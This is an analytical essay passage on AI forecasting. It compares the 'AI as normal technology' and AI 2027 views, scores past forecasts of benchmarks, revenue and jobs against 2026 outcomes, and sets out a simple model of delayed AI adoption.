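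| Before strong AGI, AI speeds up research, but not dramatically | Uncertain: METR found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as before |
| AI may still fail at errands such as booking a flight at the end of 2029 | Open: Rabanser and colleagues found little improvement in reliability up to mid-2026 |
| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 | Open, but Kokotajlo now disagrees |
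| AI won't independently discover new science by early 2029 | Wrong for mathematics, open for experimental science |

In the joint essay, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast debate with the researcher Ege Erdil, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. He gives more than a 50% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Erdil puts that chance at about 20%, and his median for full automation is 2040.

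### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The expectation about new science was the first to fail, and it failed in mathematics, where AI can most easily check its own work. In August 2026, Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, solved ten major open problems. None was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar reward. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried other major problems without success.

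On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

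Alpöge found the proof by working with Claude, though he wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line" (McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). OpenAI's October release of mathematical papers is better evidence that AI can work independently. The papers contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. People still chose the problems, and the model made progress on fewer than one in ten. But a system that solves open problems from a single prompt is, in any ordinary sense, discovering new mathematics on its own.

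The joint prediction proved wrong about mathematics more than two years before the date both sides had chosen. Excluding mathematics from science because it needs no experiments would save the prediction, and that reading is defensible, but neither side specified it in 2025.

The result is less damaging to the rest of the normal-technology argument. Proving a theorem is much more like playing chess than driving, because the proof checker Lean can check each step cheaply and without endangering anyone, so a system can practise as much as its developer can afford. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of self-driving cars allows for very fast progress in such a field. But their original essay was too sweeping in suggesting that pushing the limits of human knowledge would probably require interacting with people or experimenting on them.

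The aftermath of the proof also partly fits their account. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) recounts that Alpöge published a four-page summary and held back an AI-written draft of 250,000 pages, which he considered "slop". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code that no human has read through. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified it within a day, but people have hardly begun the work of understanding it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that mathematicians still don't know why the theorem is true.

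Yudkowsky drew a more worrying conclusion. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that can be tested, including improving AI. Ten days before the proof, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to regularly test whether AI can do open-ended research. A large part of the dispute is now about whether AI research is verifiable or open-ended. Much of the research is easy to score, but choosing what to try next is not, and AI agents have done that badly in tests so far.

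### What would count against each view

Alexander complained that Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, or even a probability, for transformative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 make sense only within the other side's worldview. They also call their central claim, that a long causal chain separates capability from impact, "almost tautological". That makes the claim very hard to refute, and no benchmark or mathematical proof could do it.

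Still, the two have made predictions that could fail. They write in the joint essay that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade, it would show that their framework had failed or was no longer useful. The software essay implies that even perfect coding agents won't cause mass layoffs. If releases started to grow as fast as code, while firms produced much more software with far fewer engineers, that would be strong evidence against that prediction.

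Some of their other predictions are harder to test. In 2025 they wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They later added that better AI would also improve human forecasters, who can use it as a tool. But if the human team can use any AI, a contest between people and AI could hardly ever show that AI is better.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position on self-improving AI has also become less clear. In September 2025 they said that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, although they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In a July 2026 lecture to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through self-improvement. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone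 out of work, a claim the two also make in "AGI is not a milestone". If their forecast excludes self-improvement, it does not address the scenario of greatest concern in *AI 2027*. If it includes self-improvement, it could be refuted by a company whose AI improved itself and then quickly transformed other industries.

The forecast is also hard to test because Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. If AI spread very fast and firms handed it critical decisions, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that society had ignored their advice. To make the forecast testable, they would have to say in advance how much control they expect people to keep.

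The critic theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the only remaining disagreement is whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and do it better, and that the answer determines whether any jobs will be left for people. This overlooks accountability, because a court could require a human judge, or a hospital could require a human surgeon, even when the AI is better.

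Another critic, in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, suspects that the view allows AI to approach AGI gradually over a few decades, and that "normal" is the wrong word for such a future. If so, the two sides differ most clearly on speed, and evidence about speed should move people between them. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds people's adoption of generative AI so normal that it is boring, but this shouldn't move people between the two sides, because *AI 2027* also forecast gradual adoption at this stage.

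The AI 2027 view makes sharper predictions, but it too can be hard to refute. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, Kokotajlo's present forecast will have failed, but a forecaster who gave some probability to much later dates can move the median and keep the model. A better test would be how fast research progresses after an AI company automates its coding. AI 2027 predicts a sharp acceleration. If several years passed and progress were still only about twice as fast as in 2024, because of scarce computing power or a lack of real-world data, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about the limits.

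Evidence from outside the AI companies would help too, but nobody collects some of the most useful data. Narayanan and Kapoor say one of the most critical gaps is how often people let AI do high-stakes work with little supervision. A rapid rise in this practice would support Alexander's view that the boldest adopters determine the pace, and it would show that the human control the slow forecast depends on was weakening.

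## How past forecasts of benchmarks and economic effects turned out

In four forecasting studies since 2019, most experts underpredicted AI benchmark scores, while people who followed AI closely got the 2025 scores about right. There is much less evidence on economic effects, but forecasts of AI companies' revenue were far too low. These results only partly support the popular view that people underpredict benchmark scores and overpredict the effects on the economy and jobs. If that view were reliably true, a forecaster could correct for it by expecting new abilities earlier, and their economic effects later, than predicted.

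### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, paid the forecasting website Metaculus to run a tournament of 111 questions about AI progress, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Open Philanthropy (2023) published an analysis of the 69 questions that had a clear answer by June 2023. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into one probability distribution for each question, and the analysis reports where in that distribution the true value fell. If the forecasts were unbiased, the true value would fall in the upper half about as often as in the lower half.

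That held for the 69 questions together, but benchmark scores tended to land in the upper half, which means forecasters had expected too little progress. Computing power and the number of research papers tended to land in the lower half. Economic indicators, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, also came out a little lower than forecast, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

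The analyst thought this fitted a picture of fast progress on well-defined tests and slower effects on the world, but doubted some of the measures. Several questions about computing power used the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers. These mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines lack the graphics chips that AI uses. Counts of new papers over six months depend heavily on conference dates. None of these measures shows whether AI helped anyone at work, so they are poor evidence that forecasters overpredict usefulness. An earlier Metaculus series, whose forecasters included AI safety experts, had 34 resolved questions and no sign of bias in either direction.

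In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and four of those concerned AI tests: competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), questions about long texts (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

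| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes came true. If the forecasts had been well calibrated and the questions independent, about one would have come true by the experts' probabilities, and probably none by the superforecasters'. But the questions weren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. Neither group foresaw how rapidly language models would improve, which made their forecasts worse on every AI question. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

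Individual participants also failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple algorithms, but trend extrapolation is a sensible starting point for benchmarks too.

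The same people overpredicted progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.6 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Forecasters may tend to overpredict progress in any technology that companies have to build and sell in the physical world. Two examples are too few to establish this, but they resemble the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor expect for AI.

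### The 2025 survey

People who followed AI more closely did better. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year. Most had heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI's analysis, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

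The table shows all 11 questions. Cybench tests AI models on tasks from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld on simple computer jobs, and FrontierMath on very hard mathematics problems. The risk questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
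| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybersecurity risk rises to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear risk rises to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| Persuasion risk rises to high | Medium | 40% chance | Void: OpenAI dropped the category |
| Model autonomy risk rises to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
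| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On average, scores on the five benchmarks rose 1.2 times as much as the median forecast. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Scores rose 1.7 times as much as forecast on Cybench and 0.8 times as much on SWE-bench Verified.

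Some forecasters thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, because a high score would suggest that their model could be used for attacks. On SWE-bench Verified, some reasoned that companies were training hard for the test and that scores climb quickly towards their ceiling once they start rising. Epoch AI finds those arguments sound and isn't sure why scores stopped at about 81%, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

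The survey has its own measurement problems. The makers of OSWorld kept changing its tasks, and changed most of them in July 2025, so scores from the start and end of the year aren't fully comparable. OpenAI also announced its o3 model while people were still answering the survey, and the top score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so much of the survey's accuracy on that question came from news that earlier respondents didn't have.

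### Why benchmark accuracy doesn't separate the worldviews

The survey did not show whether people who expect powerful AI soon understand AI progress better than others. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, compared with +0.059 for the rest (higher is better). This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

Forecasters with short timelines tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those with long timelines. But people can expect high scores and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. A large part of the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil is about how well benchmarks reflect real work, so they could both forecast every benchmark perfectly and still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy.

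The same applies to the two explanations of the gap between scores and usefulness, benchmark overstatement and diffusion lag, since both allow scores to rise quickly. To tell them apart, a survey would have to ask about later outcomes, such as whether maintainers accept more AI-written code or whether firms that already use AI heavily produce more.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the group's staff who forecast under their own names, Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 forecasters in the survey. Each did worst on a benchmark where they predicted too high a score. For Vollmer this was SWE-bench Verified, and for the other two it was RE-Bench, the benchmark on which AI 2027's main timeline model was built. They did well on Cybench. Ranking in the top tenth is a reason to trust their forecasts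 of next year's scores, but it's much weaker evidence about what those scores imply for AI research.

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought human extinction or other long-term catastrophes were.

### Expert panels since 2025

A broader group of experts has continued to underestimate benchmark results. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, known as LEAP, and asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

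In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump was smaller than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment. The leading models had each solved one (about 7%), and GPT-5.2 solved five. Between them, the earlier models had already solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no AI had solved before.

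Time horizons are a better test, because METR's trend was public when the experts answered. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked how long a task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The longest 80% horizon at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

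An increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's estimate from March 2025. By January 2026, METR's newer estimate was a little over four months, which would have given a forecast of about six hours. The experts could have come closer by extending the recent trend, as the algorithm in the 2022 tournament did.

The same survey asked when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. In METR's November 2026 results, the newest models already had horizons of roughly 7 to 10 hours, though on a changed set of tasks, so the experts' median forecast could be about four years too late.

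Experts' views of AI's long-term impact have changed much less than these misses might suggest. LEAP asked panelists in mid-2025, and again in spring 2026, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a "technology of the century" like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median forecast for when that would happen, if it does, was 2050. LEAP defined artificial general intelligence as AI that beats a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

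That date is 20 years later than the date that half the AI Digest respondents gave, even though their definition was harder to meet because it covered every task. Some of the difference may come from LEAP asking when a majority of the panel would agree, but much of it comes from who took part, so anyone quoting forecasters' expectations should specify which group they mean.

### Mathematics and forecasting

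Forecasters underestimated AI progress most in mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP (2025) asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was 60% by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less.

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work, and within 88 hours they had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, sometimes break down under extreme conditions, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and he and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

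A 60% forecast that comes true isn't a mistake, and people with longer deadlines in mind may have been surprised mostly by the timing. Metaculus users did forecast dates. In late 2025, their median date for the next solution to a Millennium Prize problem, by anyone, was September 2031, which was five years too late. Their median for the Riemann hypothesis, from only 21 people, was December 2059, which was 33 years too late.

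Ajeya Cotra's forecasts underestimated AI progress in some areas but not in others. In January 2026 she named two tasks in each of five areas, one that she gave AI an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave a 20% chance. When she scored them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI had already solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, where several systems got perfect scores, and had produced mathematics that arguably deserved a place in a top journal. A general-purpose model had finished a Pokémon game. But Cotra knew of no AI that had organised a child's birthday party from start to finish, which she had thought 80% likely, and she judged that organising a wedding with 100 guests was far out of reach.

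Overall, Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was clearly ahead, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. A computer can check a proof, but a wedding depends on caterers, guests and a budget, and mistakes are hard to undo. She expects AI to be held back there by poor reliability and judgment, areas where Rabanser and colleagues found little improvement.

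AI may also have reached a milestone in forecasting early, though people disagree more about what it means. ForecastBench, another Forecasting Research Institute project, compares AI systems with superforecasters who answered questions in 2024. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that group by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and he now thinks they are close.

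According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), several superforecasters had warned that an early AI win wouldn't mean much, because many questions were about weather, sport and share prices, where quick access to data matters more than judgment. The human scores also come from different questions in 2024, and the institute tests so many AI systems that one could beat those scores by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result. But Dominus (2026) found a related problem. On some questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current price, and none of the 527 human and AI forecasters did reliably better than that price. A system could therefore score well mostly by repeating it.

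A separate contest gives better evidence of parity. Since 2024, Metaculus has matched a team of professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead had fallen to 0.26 points, far too little to distinguish from chance. The four best individual forecasters that season were still people.

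### Revenue and public concern

The 2025 survey's worst forecast was of an economic measure, and respondents guessed too low, when on the popular view they should have guessed too high. They expected the three AI companies to have $16 billion in annualised revenue (current monthly revenue multiplied by 12), but the outcome was $30.4 billion.

The forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The actual total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which from the correct baseline would have given $13 billion to $19 billion. That would still have been well short, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

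These forecasters were among the people most optimistic about AI, yet they expected customers to spend only about half of what customers actually spent. Adoption can't have lagged as much as the forecasters thought, at least for coding tools and chatbots. But high revenue doesn't prove that customers benefit, since a firm may pay for AI because it expects gains later or because its competitors are paying. In the February 2026 survey of executives, about 90% of firms still reported no effect on employment or productivity.

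Respondents expected 2% of Americans to call computers or technology the country's most important problem, but only 0.625% did. Some had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to push the figure above 5%. Epoch AI suspects that many picked a round number, and at such low levels the choice between 1% and 2% makes a large difference.

Respondents underestimated risk, giving a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. Many argued that a model was unlikely to invent a truly new kind of threat, but they underestimated the chance that a model would qualify by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training in the subject. The rating is OpenAI's judgment of what a model could do, so it doesn't show that anyone has caused harm with one.

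### Job forecasts and the 2026 figures

None of the four studies has yet scored a forecast about jobs. The idea that people overpredict AI's effects on labour comes mainly from famous remarks.

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years, or possibly ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and medical schools still train them. Even an accurate forecast about reading scans would not have justified his advice, because radiologists also choose which scans to do, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

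The website AI Forecast Ledger (2026) grades well-known predictions about AI, and by September 2026 it had settled five. It counted the prediction of Olympiad gold in 2025 as a hit and the other four as misses. Those were Hinton's remark, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025. The one hit concerned a test, which fits the popular view. But the site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which tend to have early dates. Some of the grades are also debatable. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports that by April 2026 top engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic said AI did nearly all their coding, so Amodei may have been early rather than wrong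 about his own industry.

Kokotajlo's August 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* is a useful example because it described each year in some detail. More than a year before ChatGPT, he correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million, American controls on chip exports to China, and models that improved by writing out their reasoning before answering. His social forecasts were much less accurate. He expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, and nothing so sweeping has happened. He could forecast technical progress by extending a trend in spending and scale, but the social effects depended on how governments, companies and users would react.

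The more careful forecasts about jobs mostly have deadlines in 2030 or later. The table sets some of them beside the latest figures.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: unemployment could reach 10–20% | May 2025 | 2026 to 2030 | 4.0% in the US |
| Amodei: AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 2025 | 2026 to 2030 | 16% relative fall in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations |
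| LEAP's median expert: white-collar employment grows 2% | Mid-2025 | 2030 | Down about 700,000 since April 2023 |
| LEAP's median expert: people with up to a year's experience stay near 7% of hires at 15 big technology companies | Late 2025 | 2026, 2030 and 2040 | No 2026 result yet |

Overall employment data do not support Amodei's unemployment forecast so far. The 4.0% figure is for November 2026, when American payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off well over a million people a month in total. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres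 was 319,000 jobs above trend.

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs, and treats AI as a possible cause.

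LEAP's experts expected white-collar employment to keep growing, but more slowly than the 6.8% that the earlier trend implied for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the fall continues and AI turns out to be the main cause, they will have underpredicted AI's effect on jobs. There is reason to doubt that AI is the main cause, because the decline began in spring 2023, when few firms used AI for much, and hiring freezes after the pandemic boom could explain much of it. The fall in employment among young workers that Tawil cites is better evidence of an AI effect, because the researchers compared occupations that are more and less exposed to AI and found no similar fall for older workers. Other researchers dispute whether AI has affected employment at all.

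AI's effects should show up early in call centres. If every call centre got the 15% gain from the field study that Brookings cites, and customers raised the same number of issues, employers would need about 13% fewer staff. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs put employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the Philippines, though, contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, the industry association told The Straits Times (November 2026). A 5% fall over nearly three years is what a moderate forecaster would have predicted, and far less than anyone who expected the industry to vanish would have predicted.

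### Why the record is hard to read

The record of past forecasts overrepresents the kind of task on which AI improves fastest. A forecasting question needs an outcome that everyone can agree on, so organisers pick tests with clear scores, and AI companies can train directly on those. Cotra notes that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also made them easier for AI.

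Deadlines also distort the record. A question about whether an event will happen by 2040 can be settled in 2026 only if the event has already happened. The early surprises are therefore all events that forecasters thought less likely or further off, as with the Millennium Prize question. Where experts expected too much of AI by 2040, their mistakes won't show up for another 14 years. The bias is reversed for short deadlines such as Hinton's, because the predictions that fail are settled first.

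Very few of the results are independent. The 2022 tournament had four AI benchmarks, and scores on all four rose for the same reason. In the 2025 survey, 111 respondents gave an 80% interval for revenue, and only 58% of the intervals contained the true figure. This is weak evidence of widespread overconfidence, because all of them were forecasting the same number and one surprise could make many of them wrong together. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the intervals contained the result, which is close to the expected 80%.

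The wording of a question can also change what people think they are answering. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. titotal, the critic of the AI 2027 models, showed how far these two numbers can differ. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, but that 20% would choose it even if it didn't. The expected share is

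0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

so the honest answer to the survey question is 36%, although the expert's probability of rapid progress is 23%. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, said that he had misread the question, and others probably did too. The institute corrected its report. It had asked about the panel's future opinion so that it could score the answers in 2030, which is reasonable, but nobody can now tell how much of the 23% is about AI and how much is about the panel. titotal suggests asking experts directly for their own probability as well.

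### What correction a forecaster can apply

The evidence supports correcting one kind of forecast, the dates that broad expert panels give for tasks a computer can check. The panels' forecast of METR's time horizons implied a doubling time of seven months when the recent trend was a little over four, which would make their waiting times about 1.6 times too long. Results beat Cotra's more optimistic forecast by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. If an expert panel expects AI to pass a test that a computer can check in five years, a forecaster can reasonably shorten that to three or four.

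A forecaster who already extrapolates the latest trend shouldn't apply this correction, because it would count the same evidence twice. It also shouldn't be applied to forecasts by the AI Futures Project's staff, because the named staff's biggest misses in the 2025 survey were overpredictions, and real progress has been 65 to 90% as fast as in AI 2027.

Past forecasts give no reason to shorten timelines for work that depends on judgment or on other people. Cotra's forecasts for logistics were about right or a little early, and too few forecasts of this kind have been scored to estimate a bias. The 2025 survey gives some reason to raise forecasts of customer spending on AI, but one year of exceptional growth is weak evidence that the next will be the same. The survey gives no reason to raise productivity forecasts, which none of these studies scored.

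Forecasts of job losses need longer deadlines more than smaller numbers. Hinton, Amodei and Altman all gave dates within five years, and the forecasts that have failed so far did so by missing their deadlines. The effects may still come, especially since white-collar and call-centre figures have started to move in the predicted direction. A fair adjustment is to treat an executive's date as the earliest plausible one and put much of the probability years later. LEAP's hiring forecast for 2026 will be one of the first job forecasts from a large expert panel that anyone can score.

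## Deployment overhang: how delayed adoption could arrive at once

When AI's economic effects don't arrive by the forecast date, the forecaster may have overestimated AI's capabilities, or only how quickly firms would adopt it. In the second case, the effects are still to come, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. This increases the deployment overhang, the useful capability that nobody is using yet. If something then led many firms to speed up adoption at about the same time, years of delayed change could arrive together.

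### An illustrative model

A simple model with invented numbers shows how large such a shock could be. It measures capability and use on one scale, where a unit is one year of AI progress, so capability grows by g = 1 unit a year. Firms close a fraction λ (the Greek letter lambda) of the gap between capability and use each year. The gap G therefore changes at the rate

dG/dt = g − λG

While the gap is small, capability grows faster than firms' use of it, so the gap widens. It stops widening when the two grow at the same rate, at G = g/λ. If capability grows by 1 unit a year and λ is 0.25, the gap settles at 4 units, and firms get about as much from AI as they would by fully using the systems of four years earlier. From then on, use also grows by 1 unit a year, so the size of the gap can't be inferred from how fast use is growing.

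Now suppose λ jumps from 0.25 to 1. Use grows by λG a year, so its growth immediately rises from 1 unit a year to 4, then slows as the gap shrinks towards its new level of 1. Use rises by 4 − 3/e, or about 2.9 units, in the first year instead of 1, and by another 1.7 in the second.

Use would keep rising even if AI stopped improving. With g at 0 and λ still at 0.25, it would rise by 0.9 units in the next year, compared with 1 before, and by 2.5 units over four years. A plateau in capability would therefore take years to show up in the economy, and so would an acceleration. METR's investigation found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If g doubled across the whole industry, use would rise by 1.1 units in the first year, while the gap would grow from 4 to 4.9.

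The real gap may not have settled yet. If it was zero when ChatGPT came out four years ago, and λ has been 0.25 since, it would now be only 2.5 units. From there, the same jump in λ would raise use by about 2 units in the first year.

This analysis assumes that the whole gap is unused capability. If part of it comes from benchmarks overstating what models can do, firms have less left to deploy. The table starts from an observed gap of 4 units between the capability the scores imply and the capability firms use, and shows what happens when λ rises to 1.

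| Share of the gap due to overstatement | True gap | λ before the change | Rise in use in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.25 | 2.9 |
| Half | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Three-quarters | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| All | 0 | Use keeps pace with ability | 1.0 |

When overstatement explains three-quarters of the gap, firms are already adopting as fast as they would after the jump, so growth in use doesn't change. When it explains the whole gap, there is no delayed adoption to catch up on. Before the jump, the scores and the growth in use look the same in every row, so a forecaster who has only those two series can't tell whether the economy is due for a year of nearly triple growth in use or an ordinary year.

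Even if benchmarks overstate what agents can do, adoption could still jump in one other way. Agents might be able to do most of a job but fail unpredictably, so employers hold back. Fixing that fault would bring the agents' real ability up to their scores and remove the employers' reason for waiting at the same time.

### Agents that fit in like new staff

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a jump of this kind in June 2024 in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay in his series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that firms must do a lot of tedious work to get value from intermediate models, because they have to change their workflows and build software around each one. A "drop-in remote worker" would require much less of this work, because it could join calls, read shared documents, message colleagues and work independently for weeks to finish a project, as a new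 employee does.

Aschenbrenner thought more capable AI agents might well arrive before firms had finished integrating weaker models. If the agents needed little integration, firms could skip the unfinished work, and the economic value of AI would rise in a "somewhat discontinuous" way, which he called a "sonic boom" effect. Agents seem likely to arrive that early, since most firms still use AI only lightly, but it is harder to judge whether they will need little integration.

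The same essay describes a different overhang, inside the models. GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text), which Aschenbrenner compared to a few minutes of human thought. He guessed that fairly small changes in training might let a model use millions of tokens, equivalent to months of thought. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months after the essay, and the time horizons of the best models have since grown from minutes to about a working week. Better reasoning was only one cause, but the growth still suggests that removing one obstacle can release a lot of ability quickly.

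The best evidence on adoption comes from programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, says that coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, while adoption was slower in other sectors. In the model, use trails capability by 1/λ years, so that range corresponds loosely to a λ between 0.25 and 1.

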